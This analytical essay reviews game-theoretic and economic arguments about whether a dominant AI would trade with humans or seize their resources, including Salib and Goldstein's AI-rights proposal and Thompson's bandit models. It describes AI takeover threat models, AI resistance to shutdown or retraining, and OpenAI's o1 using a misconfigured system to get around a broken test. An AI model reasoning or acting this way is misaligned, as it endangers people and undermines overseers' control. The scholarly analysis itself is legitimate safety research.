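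Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum, among others, have pressed the main objection to theories of this kind. If justice consists of terms that people accept because they need one another's restraint or help, it excludes anyone who can offer neither. That leaves out young infants, some people with severe disabilities, and animals, the groups that most need protection. Hume would say that we still owe them kindness, but kindness depends on the goodwill of the giver, and someone fed out of pity has no claim when the food stops. Vanderschraaf's repeated game partly answers the objection by showing that self-interested people could protect those who can never contribute, provided everyone else already follows the rule.

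This is a serious objection to a theory of what people owe each other. It starts from the conviction that we owe infants protection and concludes that any theory implying otherwise must be wrong. But that conviction is not evidence about how a self-interested agent would behave. The objection even relies on the prediction that self-interest will not always lead the strong to protect the weak, because if it always did, a theory based on self-interest would not exclude them. Someone can agree with Barry and Nussbaum about justice and still expect an AI without moral concern to treat powerless people as Hume feared.

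The same examples also limit the prediction. Most parents look after their infants out of love, even though infants can neither pay nor punish them. So when one party lacks power, the stronger party loses one reason to treat it well but may have others. The argument about AI therefore also needs the premise that the AI cares too little about people's welfare to forgo what it could gain at their expense.

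### A formal model of taking and trading

In the AI version of the argument, Hobbes's irresistible ruler becomes an AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, which means much the same as dominance. The argument usually begins with Steve Omohundro's claim that AI agents with almost any goal will converge on certain "basic drives", such as acquiring resources. An AI with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of making paperclips could both use more energy and computing power, so both have a reason to acquire them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, summarises Omohundro's claim in *New paper* (2015).

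Critics replied that trade is also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems would learn to cooperate, or that the universe is large enough for these systems to leave people alone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tests these replies with a mathematical model.

The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. A single agent chooses actions in every region, and some actions use up or produce resources. The agent scores each region's final state, adds up the scores, and follows whichever plan gives the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if the region's state never affects the total. A *cheap lunch* is a course of action in one region that returns at least the resources put into it and yields something extra. Solar panels, for example, eventually produce as much energy as it took to make them.

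Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about this agent:

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans, then at least one best plan extracts resources from that region.
2. If those resources would let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan extracts resources from the region.
3. The same holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as it cares by less than the extra score it could gain elsewhere.

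Their example, the Bit Universe, makes the last two results easy to check. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose humans live in a region reading 1, 0, 1, 1, and the agent gets a point for every 1 in a second region, which reads 0, 0, 0, 0. If the agent leaves the human region alone, it must burn two digits in the second region to change the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns the human region, it has enough energy to change all four digits in the second region, and it scores 4. The theorems guarantee that the agent will interfere unless the state of the human region affects its score by at least 2 points.

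An agent that cares about the human region does not necessarily help its inhabitants. If the agent also gets points for 1s in that region, its best plan there leaves at most one 0 and either burns the rest or turns them into 1s. Humans who liked the original pattern lose it either way.

The theorems do not show that the agent prefers force to trade, since trade also brings in resources. Any preference for force comes from the rule that the agent follows the highest-scoring plan, which leads it to choose whichever of trade and seizure yields more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade could be the easiest way to get resources from people, but only as long as the machine is "not much more powerful than the human race in aggregate".

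The model's assumptions leave out most of what makes conflict risky. The agent knows what every action will do, so it never has to risk a war whose outcome is uncertain. The model includes humans only in how their region responds to the agent, not as players with strategies of their own. That response could include fighting back, and an attack that used up more than it gained would not be a "cheap lunch". The model can therefore represent resistance, but it gives no reason to expect that resistance to be weak. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave for later work the treatment of other, similarly powerful agents, which might stop the first one. They also note that no practical system could maximise its score perfectly, though they expect a capable approximation to strip a region of its resources if it found a way to do so.

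Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a more convincing answer to the idea that the AI would go elsewhere. An agent can use both Earth and the asteroid belt, even if the belt may be a better place for solar panels. If it faced no opposition and did not care about people, it would leave Earth alone only if extracting Earth's resources used up more than it yielded. They find that implausible, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds perhaps another 100 million joules in living matter.

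### Why the Sun's size would not help

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, makes the same point without the mathematics. He imagines superintelligences building a shell around the Sun to capture its energy. Earth blocks only about 0.0000000454% of the Sun's light, so they would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for it. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion, is $77.18, and Arnault does not give that sum to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky's argument is that an agent gives up even a small part of its resources only for something it wants.

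Yudkowsky argues that humans could buy sunlight from a superhuman AI only if they used it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light. He compares this to selling Arnault a cookie for $77, which would require both that Arnault get $77 worth of pleasure from it and that he have no cheaper way to get one. The law of comparative advantage, under which a more productive party can still gain by trading with a less productive one, does not guarantee that humans could meet this condition, because it assumes that both parties go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to cover the cost of their hay.

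Arnault refuses to give strangers $77, but he doesn't take $77 from them either, and cutting off Earth's light is more like taking. Theft would expose him to police and courts, and he may think it wrong. Yudkowsky's comparison treats the Sun's whole output as the AI's income, which assumes that nobody can stop the AI from claiming it. To an AI that only counted its energy, giving up a unit and failing to take one would be the same loss, so the analogy holds for an AI that is already dominant, but it doesn't show how the AI became dominant.

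In the second half of the essay, Yudkowsky argues that market pressure works against the hope that superintelligences might be easygoing and stop after taking a modest share. A company whose AI retired to the woods with one solar panel would consider the project a failure and build another AI, and if that company gave up, its competitors would continue. He says this argument doesn't require every AI to be ambitious, just as not every human has to be Elon Musk.

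As evidence that training produces persistence, Yudkowsky describes an incident from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. Testers asked the model to break into a piece of software, but a fault stopped the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found another misconfigured system, and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed the hidden text it was looking for. Yudkowsky says that training had rewarded the model for reaching correct answers, and that finding ways around obstacles is part of reaching them. In the same way, a strong chess program feels nothing but fights for every pawn because that helps it win.

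He adds two more technical reasons. A lazy AI might find that building a hardworking successor took the least effort. An AI whose training had left it with many different goals would probably have at least one that it could always advance a little further with more energy.

The o1 incident shows an AI using unexpected means to complete a task people had set it. It gives less reason to think that the AI would want unlimited energy once the task was over. The argument from competition is stronger because it requires only one ambitious system among many. But the essay does not address the possibility that, if many companies build superintelligences and only some of those systems are ambitious, the others may have reason to stop any that try to take everything. Competition makes an ambitious AI likely, but it could also make it harder for that AI to become dominant, unless the other systems joined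 it.

In a later addition, Yudkowsky says that he is arguing only against the claim that unaligned superintelligences would spare humanity because the solar system is large. He does not deny that Arnault could spend $77 on something he liked. Keeping everyone alive at 100 watts each would take about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI could easily spare that energy, so human survival would depend on whether it wanted to.

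### Do the powerful trade with the powerless today?

According to *AGI & War*, an essay on LessWrong, the economist Garett Jones suggested in a series of tweets that today's huge differences in power are evidence against an AI catastrophe, because powerful countries mostly trade with weak ones. If trade is so profitable and war so expensive, it is hard to see why even greater power should make war the better choice.

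The essay accepts this as a reasonable description of the present, using the United States and Mexico as its example. The United States might be able to conquer Mexico easily, but most of an economy's output comes from people's work, and people are hard to control by force. A war would destroy much of what made Mexico worth having, and the United States would lose an important trading partner.

On this account, competition from AGI would drive the value of human work down to the cost of running an AGI. People would then live mainly on income from property, and property such as land and mines is easier to seize than willing labour. A conqueror could replace the inhabitants with copies of its own AI and keep the income.

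An example using the previous section's condition for peace shows the difference. Suppose a weak country produces 10 a round, of which 8 comes from its people's work and 2 from land and machines. A strong neighbour gains 3 a round from trade and is certain to win a war, at a cost of 50. With w = 0.99, a steady flow is worth 100 times its value per round, so peace is worth 300. If the people stop working after a conquest, the country is worth only 200 and an attack nets 150, so the neighbour keeps the peace. If machines instead do most of the work, so that 9 of the 10 comes from land and machines, the country is worth 900 to a conqueror and an attack nets 850. The neighbour now has a reason to attack, even though it is no stronger and trade is as profitable as before.

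This is a good answer to Jones, but it also weakens the claim that power alone decides whether cooperation holds. In the first case, a country certain to lose a war was safe because most of its wealth came from work that a conqueror could not command. The answer also depends on a forecast about the value of human labour, which could be wrong. Its example is a country that owns AGI, so the danger it describes could arise even if every AI obeyed its owners.

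Jones's evidence is open to another doubt, because the United States is much stronger than Mexico but not stronger than the rest of the world put together. An invasion would alarm its allies and give its rivals an opportunity, and many Americans would oppose it on moral grounds. Today's trade between strong and weak countries is therefore limited evidence of how a party with no one to fear would behave.

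### Stronger than whom?

These writers all set extreme conditions. Hobbes gives the right to rule to a man whose power is irresistible, and Hume withholds justice from creatures incapable of any resistance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an AI that can rearrange the human world, and people cannot prevent it from doing so. Being the strongest party is not enough to meet any of these conditions. Hobbes counts even the strongest man as an equal, because an alliance of weak men can still endanger him.

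In its best form, the argument shows only that self-interest stops protecting the weaker side when the stronger side can defeat everyone else combined with little loss to itself and would gain more by taking than by trading. It does not show that cooperation needs rough equality. Even a superhuman AI might depend on people for electricity and repairs, or face other AI systems as capable as itself.

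Much then depends on whether the others would combine. Hobbes's alliance consists of people "in the same danger", and they have to recognise the danger in time and trust one another enough to act. In the earlier example, a weak side deterred attack because it could inflict losses of 690. If ten countries could each inflict 100, they would be safe as long as at least seven fought. An AI that persuaded or frightened four into staying out could attack the rest without becoming any stronger.

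## The view that trade and law can keep the peace with powerful AI

A strong party has a reason to keep the peace when it expects more from trade than from conquest, so one way to prevent a war with powerful AI would be to make trade with it more valuable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose doing this through law. They would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who injures them, all of which companies already have. They think these rights would make humans safer, because an AI that could get what it wanted by trading would have less reason to fight. The argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve rights.

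### Three classes of AI

Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by how they would fare in a conflict with humanity. Humans can reliably control a *low-power* AI, however much its goals differ from theirs. A *high-power* AI could reliably overpower humanity, which is roughly what dominance means. A *moderate-power* AI would have some chance of escaping or ending human control, but trying would be seriously risky for it.

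The proposal is meant for moderate-power AIs. Humans don't need to bargain with a low-power AI to stay safe from it, and Salib and Goldstein doubt that law could restrain a high-power one. If the first AIs that people considered for rights were already high-power, they write, "We are dead either way." They expect the moderate class to be wide, covering AIs of roughly human ability with a large margin on both sides. It might include superintelligent AIs that could still gain something from people. It could also include an AI less clever than a person, since such an AI could copy itself instantly and work around the clock.

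Salib and Goldstein therefore agree with the pessimists that an AI could become too strong to bargain with, but disagree about how strong it would have to be and what would happen before then.

### Why they expect conflict without rights

Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company gains by replacing it. The AI can't achieve its goals once the company has shut it down or retrained it, so it has a reason to resist. Police and governments would back the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too. Legal penalties would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

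Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game between humans and AIs, in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
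| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, because it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other holds back, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back.

The payoffs rest on four assumptions. The winner gains the use of the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of those resources, attacking is better than waiting to be attacked, and a war in which both sides attack is the most destructive. Different payoffs could produce a different game. If a one-sided attack did so much damage that the winner got only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it, and the game would be a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge such alternatives but chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because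 it is the hardest case, so a remedy that works there has a good chance of working elsewhere. Their prediction of near-certain conflict depends on that choice, which matters later when they weigh the risks of their own proposal.

### Why a right not to be shut down is not enough

The simplest way to reassure an AI would be to promise not to delete it. Humans could still make it work for them almost all the time, so Salib and Goldstein replace the humans' option to "attack" with one to "exploit". This raises the payoff for an AI that obeys from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI prefers obeying to attacking (1,500 versus 1,000), and humans prefer exploiting it to ignoring it (3,500 versus 3,000).

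The result is peace through submission. If humans became kinder and left the AI alone, it would do better to attack them, getting 5,000 instead of 3,000.

One of Salib and Goldstein's two objections to relying on this right is that it works only with certain payoffs. The AI must get more than 1,000 to obey, and humans must get more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, so the two payoffs must add up to more than 4,000. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no division of 3,999 can meet both conditions.

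This objection is weaker than it looks. Salib and Goldstein get 3,999 by assuming that one-sided attacks cause greater losses. Humans who exploit an obedient AI don't need to attack it, so they may avoid that extra loss, and there could still be more than 4,000 to divide.

Their objection about credibility is stronger. Humans give something up to protect the AI, and the more generous the protection, the more they could gain by withdrawing it. An AI that expected them to do so would attack first, and humans who expected the AI to attack would do the same. Humans would be even more tempted to break their promise if they thought the AI was growing stronger.

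### How trade changes the game

An ordinary sale presents the same problem on a small scale. Once one side has handed over the goods or the money, the other does better by giving nothing in return. Salib and Goldstein assign a sale the same payoffs Axelrod used in his tournaments, where each side gets 3 from an honest exchange.

Contract law changes these payoffs by making a cheat pay damages. If one side breaks the contract, each side gets 2, so both do better by keeping it and getting 3.

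A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Ordinary contracts are more practical. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. It would need property rights to stop its owner from confiscating the computing time. It would also need tort rights, which allow people to sue for injuries, because humans could otherwise threaten to destroy it unless it accepted bad terms. As a warning, Salib and Goldstein quote a history of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all its victims' assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones, who might disappear into prison with their debts unpaid.

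Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, because these rights could help AIs gain power quickly or in secret. They take no firm view on political rights such as voting.

They then combine trade with the original conflict. In each round, the two sides can trade and gain 3 each, or either side can attack and end the game. A side that attacks while the other is trading finishes with 5,000. But after 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has 5,001, so both do better by trading than by attacking.

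Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly could stay honest without a court, as long as w, the chance of another round, was above 0.5. Law is more useful for deals between strangers. New law is also needed here because current law lets owners take whatever their AIs earn. Salib and Goldstein describe the courts as a neutral third party. That may be true in a dispute between two people, but an AI suing a human would have to trust human judges.

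Salib and Goldstein cite studies of human conflicts as evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis offered the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade between countries to peace as finding the opposite. The evidence supports a general tendency, with many exceptions. Like Jones's point about strong and weak countries, it is less informative about a party with no one to fear.

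### How patient the two sides must be

The figure of 1,667 rounds counts a gain in the distant future as fully as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting future gains would, in general, simply mean that trade needed more rounds to come out ahead. This is true only if the discount is small enough. Trade that continues indefinitely is worth 3/(1 − w), which is greater than 5,000 only when

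**w > 0.9994.**

At w = 0.9995, trade is worth 6,000 in total, and its running total passes 5,000 after 3,583 rounds. At w = 0.999, trade is worth only 3,000 in total, so it never reaches 5,000.

How demanding this condition is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade once a year, each must value next year's gain at more than 99.94% of this year's. If they trade every day, each must value a gain one year away at more than about 80% of today's, which is a much easier condition to meet. But w also includes the chance that the arrangement will end. Even an AI that traded every day and cared equally about all future gains would prefer to attack if it thought there was more than about a one in five chance each year of humans ending the trade. Larger gains would relax the condition. If each trade were worth 30 instead of 3, w would only need to be above 0.994.

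The model also undervalues peace. In the original game, two sides that ignored each other got 3,000 each, but the combined game omits this option and includes only the gains from trade. If trading partners also kept the 3,000, trade would have to add only 2,000, and w would have to exceed 0.9985.

A different simplification makes peace look easier than it would be. In the combined game, an attacker finishes with 5,000 however long it has been trading, as if the attack wiped out its earlier earnings. A real attacker would probably keep those earnings, in which case only the trade still to come could deter it. An example in Salib and Goldstein's appendix has three rounds, with 4 points a round for trade and 10 for a one-sided attack. Attacking appears to be a mistake if the 10 is compared with the 12 from three rounds of trade, but a player who traded twice, kept the 8 points, and attacked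 in the third round would finish with 18.

Trade also makes the other side richer and therefore a more valuable target. In the simple condition for peace given earlier, the strong side weighs the value of future dealings against what it could seize. If trade increases both, more trade may not make either side safer.

### The fear of being attacked first

War remains possible even when trade is worth more than any attack. If one side expects the other to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the game with these payoffs a stag hunt.

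Suppose lasting trade is worth X to each side, and one side thinks the other will attack with probability q. Trading is then worth (1 − q)X on average, and attacking is worth 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q). The table gives the highest q at which trading is still the better choice.

| Value of lasting trade (X) | Trading is better if q is below |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

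Trade is therefore not always a safe choice when X is above 5,000. If X is 5,001, a one in a thousand suspicion is enough to cause a war between two sides that would both rather trade.

Salib and Goldstein are more optimistic because they expect the gains from trade to be enormous. They say that cooperation passes two standard tests for choosing between equilibria. *Payoff dominance* favours the equilibrium that is better for everyone, which is trade when X is above 5,000. *Risk dominance* favours the choice that does better when the other side is equally likely to make either choice. Trade passes this test only when X is above 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 rounds without discounting. In the appendix example, trade is worth 12, a one-sided attack 10 and mutual attack 2. Salib and Goldstein say that only cooperation is risk-dominant in this example, but the two choices tie, since each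 is worth an average of 6 against an opponent who is equally likely to trade or attack.

Salib and Goldstein also use the stag hunt to answer people who think law makes no difference. The realist school of international relations holds that countries obey international law only when it suits them, and one could say the same about humans and AIs. On this view, if trade were so profitable, AIs would get their rights without any change in the law. Salib and Goldstein reply that judges will not ignore written law to enforce an AI's contract, and that companies are unlikely to open bank accounts for outdated AIs unless the law requires it. Even if law could not change the payoffs, granting rights would show AIs that humans intended to trade, which could prevent a war that neither side wanted.

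### Who decides whether to attack?

The model has only two players, although there are billions of humans and might be many AIs. Salib and Goldstein point out that theories of war often treat a country as one player. They add that copies of an AI with identical goals might act together, and that the first AGI might discourage people from investing in other AGIs.

Humanity is harder to treat as one player. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that a company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone else bears most of the risk of retaliation. A company could therefore find an attack worthwhile even if humanity as a whole would lose by it. AI rights might prevent this by making the attack illegal, but an AI would also have to consider companies and governments in countries that had not granted them.

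The presence of many AIs would change the calculation too. Suppose ten AIs share gains from trade worth 10,000, so that each gets 1,000. An AI that expected to win a war by itself and keep 5,000 would prefer to attack, although the total gains of the ten would fall. The other nine would have a reason to stop it, since they would lose their gains from trade. Whether they could stop it would depend on their strength and how early they noticed.

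### How strong is too strong?

Salib and Goldstein concede that "at the limit of AI power, no human-AI cooperation is possible", because an all-powerful AI could win a war with almost no losses and would have no use for human help. They argue that an AI's choice depends on whether it would gain more from defeating humanity than from continuing to trade, so an AI that was likely to win might still keep the peace.

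Salib and Goldstein think AI is far from the point where it could disregard the losses from war and the gains from trade. To disregard the losses from war, an AI would have to be almost certain of winning, have cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything valuable, and strike before humans could destroy the resources it wanted. To disregard the gains from trade, it would have to have nothing worth paying humans to do. They argue that comparative advantage could keep human work useful even to an AI that was better at everything, though they accept that this might not last.

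But attacking can become worthwhile before an AI reaches either limit. Suppose future trade with humans is worth 4,000 to an AI and victory would be worth 10,000. If it has a 60% chance of winning and would lose 3,000 in the fighting, war is worth 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000, so the AI keeps trading. If its chance rises to 80% and its losses fall to 2,000, war is worth 8,000 − 2,000 = 6,000, so it attacks, even though it still has a one in five chance of losing and still benefits from trade. Salib and Goldstein describe how powerful an AI would be if it had *no* reason to cooperate, but war becomes likely as soon as the reasons to attack are stronger than the reasons to cooperate.

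Their practical suggestions aim to ensure that an AI would lose a lot by going to war. An off switch for AI would help deter an attack even if it worked only some of the time. Humans could also build a system that would wreck the world's production of advanced computer chips if an AI attacked. They compare this with burning crops before a retreat, except that losing the chips would hurt the AI much more than it hurt people.

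The chip system, which would let humans wreck chip production, may be a better deterrent than an off switch because it would give the AI less reason to fear being attacked first. A good off switch gives the AI more to lose by attacking, but it also makes a surprise attack more attractive to humans, so the AI might strike early to disable it. Wrecking chip production would not disarm an AI that already had plenty of chips, so humans would gain little by doing it first.

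### Would rights make an AI too powerful?

An AI with the right to make contracts and own property could become rich. It could spend the money on computing power and research to improve itself, or on weapons and political influence. A moderate-power AI might therefore use its rights to become a high-power one, and then attack when humans could no longer resist.

Salib and Goldstein take this worry seriously, but they think rights would reduce the danger overall. Their reasoning depends on how powerful the AI is. Rights would make little difference to a low-power AI, which would remain too weak even with extra resources, and they would not restrain a high-power one. A moderate-power AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst, rights would delay the war and make it harder for humans to win.

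This reply depends on the assumption that war is almost certain without rights. To use invented figures, suppose that humans would have an even chance of winning a war now, and that rights would prevent that war but leave a 30% chance that the AI later became unbeatable and attacked. If war is certain without rights, granting them lowers humans' chance of losing from 50% to 30%. If the chance of war without rights is only 40%, granting them raises humans' chance of losing from 20% to 30%. The case for rights is therefore much weaker if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

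Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving themselves without human oversight. It could also require them to report how they use their computing power and to hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI behaves. Because an offence might do no immediate harm, penalties would depend on how much it helped the AI gain power. They see the ability to enforce these duties as a further benefit of rights, because an AI that owns property has something to lose.

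Fines deter an AI only while courts can collect them. An AI one step away from being able to ignore the courts would have little reason to fear a fine for taking that step. Legal duties backed by fines would therefore help only if humans detected the growth in the AI's power early enough to stop it by other means.

### Could humans still shut an AI down?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objects to AI rights in general. In a *Guardian* interview quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, a Substack essay updated in January 2026, he said that demanding rights for AIs "would be a huge mistake". He pointed out that advanced AIs already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and said that rights would eventually mean people were not allowed to shut them down. The essay replies that human rights law has always balanced competing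 rights, and that protecting one group has never required another to give up all its rights.

Bengio's objection applies only partly to Salib and Goldstein's proposal. They reject relying on a right not to be shut down, but their tort rights would let an AI sue someone who destroyed it, so a company could no longer delete an AI whenever it liked. They expect that people would still act in an emergency despite these rights. If AIs tried to seize power and failed, people would probably unite against them and override their rights.

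That answer may reassure humans, but it gives AIs a reason to doubt the rights. A government could also withdraw them for less urgent reasons, such as to confiscate AIs' wealth. Salib and Goldstein point out that few governments tax foreign companies or immigrants so heavily that their property rights become worthless, even where they cannot vote, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. But foreign companies and immigrants can often leave, and their home countries may retaliate. An AI whose computers were all in one country might have neither protection. It might also worry that a disaster caused by a different AI would cost it its own rights. The more likely it thought this was, the less it would expect to gain from future trade.

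## The view that self-interest would restrain even an unbeatable AI

Salib and Goldstein concede that no bargain could hold with an all-powerful AI. But the economist Henry Thompson argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) that an AI nobody could resist would still usually take only part of what people had, because taking everything would leave it poorer later.

Thompson's AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc for this, which humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson begins with humans in a fairly strong position and then weakens that position in three stages.

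### When people can punish theft

In Thompson's starting case, the AI would rather steal zinc than pay the market price, but it would rather pay than steal and be punished with a fine or a limit on its electricity. It therefore buys the zinc if it expects people to punish theft. People will punish theft if they lose less from punishing it than from the theft itself. If they would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing it, they would punish it, so the AI trades. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, they would not, so the AI steals.

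Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. An AI could exploit that tolerance by stealing 10 again and again. But if a single punishment costing 15 would end a long series of thefts, people would have good reason to carry it out.

### When people can leave

Thompson next supposes that the AI can evade any punishment, but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territories. People can move to one of these territories and take some of their capacity to produce zinc with them. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". The idea resembles the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 argument that people choose between towns partly by comparing taxes and services.

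The AI can steal everything, which is worth S to it, or *skim* a smaller amount, T, and leave people enough to make them stay. If it steals everything, people leave for good and it gets only s in each later round. Skimming is worth T/(1 − w) in total and stealing is worth S + ws/(1 − w), so the AI skims when

**w ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).**

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI skims if w is at least 0.67. It never pays for zinc, because skimming gets it more.

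Moving to another territory protects only what people can take with them, such as their skills, and not a farm or a mine. It also helps only if a neighbouring AI would treat them better. Thompson suggests that a neighbour might take less because it needed less zinc or was more benevolent.

### When one AI rules everyone

People may have nowhere to go if the AIs collude or if one is far stronger than the rest. For this case, Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who argues in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that *roving bandits* under anarchy steal so much that people have no incentive to produce. A *stationary bandit* stays in one place and takes a regular share as tax. Because it gains when people there produce more, which Olson calls having an "encompassing interest" in the territory, it has reason to keep order and leave them part of their output.

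Suppose farmers would produce 100 units a year if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax reduces their output by one unit.

| Tax rate | Farmers produce | Ruler takes | Farmers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler collects the most at a tax rate of 50%. It could collect more in one year by announcing that rate and then seizing the whole harvest of 50, but it would get nothing more if the farmers never planted again. Steady taxation is worth 25/(1 − w), which exceeds 50 when w is above 0.5. This is Thompson's condition for skimming, with S = 50, T = 25 and s = 0.

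A ruler who expects to lose power soon has less reason for restraint. Olson points out that such a ruler gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in the time left. If a herd is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, then, ignoring discounting, a ruler with five years left gets 50 by taxing it and 100 by seizing it. A ruler with twenty years left gets 200 by taxing it. Dourado notes in *An Olsonian puzzle* that secure autocrats should therefore set lower taxes than those who fear being deposed.

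Thompson expects a superhuman AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. But an AI that could run forever might still expect a rival or a newer model to replace it within a year, and would then have reason to take what it could. In Thompson's argument, rivals restrain an AI by giving people somewhere else to go, but they also weaken that restraint by shortening the time over which the AI can expect to collect taxes.

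Thompson adds that the AI might limit itself, for example with a fixed tax schedule, because people who trusted those limits would produce more. Nobody could enforce the limits, but if the AI broke them, it would collect less later.

The farmers submit to this arrangement rather than cooperate fairly. At the 50% rate, they keep a quarter of what they could have produced without taxes, and they cannot refuse the terms. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what the owner could extract. He describes this self-interest as "a shield against gratuitous cruelty", though it would not protect anyone from cruelty that increased output.

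### When the AI has no long-term stake

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI can take from people only once, so it has no future taxes to protect. His solution comes from the economist Peter Leeson's research on west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) describes middlemen who travelled inland to obtain goods from producers and were strong enough to rob them. Leeson (2005) attributes their advantage mainly to their mobility, which let them plunder and escape, and to their control over the producers' access to guns.

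The producers protected themselves by keeping very little that anyone could steal. A middleman who made a long and costly journey would find almost nothing to take, but he could pay in advance for goods and collect them later. The producers also demanded tribute from visiting traders to compensate for the risk of dealing with them.

In Thompson's version, people first decide whether to produce a surplus or only enough for themselves. The AI will steal any surplus. If there is none, it gains more by using its resources elsewhere than by stealing the little that people have. It can also pay in advance for zinc that people will produce later, and does so if it values the later gain highly enough. For example, if the completed deal is worth 10 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 6 now, it pays as long as it values a later gain at 60% or more of an immediate one.

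Anyone who produced a surplus would lose it, so each producer has a reason not to produce one, whatever the others do. This strategy therefore doesn't require people to organise a strike.

But the model ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI never has a chance to take back its payment. In practice, an unbeatable AI could do that unless it had paid with something people had already used, such as food or medical treatment.

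The model also leaves out forced labour. A middleman who was only passing through could not supervise people's work, but an AI that stayed, or left machines behind, could punish them for producing too little. Refusing to work protects people only if the AI cannot force them to work, or if forced work is much less valuable than voluntary work.

Thompson says that human welfare falls with each extension of his model, but in his payoffs, people who sell on credit do as well as those who can punish theft, and better than those who pay taxes. Oddly, an AI with no stake in the future looks better for people than an AI with one, because the model doesn't let the AI with no stake coerce anyone.

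### Must three things go wrong at once?

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures together: people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. These failures may not be independent, since a single dominant AI could make both punishment and escape impossible. If each failure had a one in two chance and all three were independent, the chance of all three occurring together would be one in eight. If the first two always occurred together, it would be one in four.

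A more serious problem is that even a far-sighted AI might steal everything. In Thompson's model, doing so reduces the AI's later income because nothing replaces the lost human output. But if the AI could remove the farmers and work the land with its own machines, s in the condition for restraint would include whatever the machines produced after costs.

| Machines' net output per year | The AI keeps the farmers if w is at least |
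|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 0.96 |
| More than 25 | No value of w is enough |

Once the machines produce more than the 25 that the AI could collect in tax, greater patience no longer protects the farmers. Like the one-off cost of a war, the cost of replacing the farmers matters less to a patient AI. Suppose the machines cost 200 to build and bring in 30 a year instead of 25. The extra 5 a year is worth 50 to an AI with w = 0.9, which keeps the farmers, and 500 to an AI with w = 0.99, which replaces them.

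So Thompson's conclusion depends on the condition that Yudkowsky set for selling sunlight, that what the AI gets from people must be worth more than what it could make with the same resources. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote with comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at producing zinc, but its processing power could be more valuable in interstellar engineering, so it would leave the zinc to them. This argument accounts for what else the AI could do with its processing power, but not for what else it could do with the land and energy that people use. It therefore doesn't show that human work will remain valuable enough for the AI to leave people those resources.

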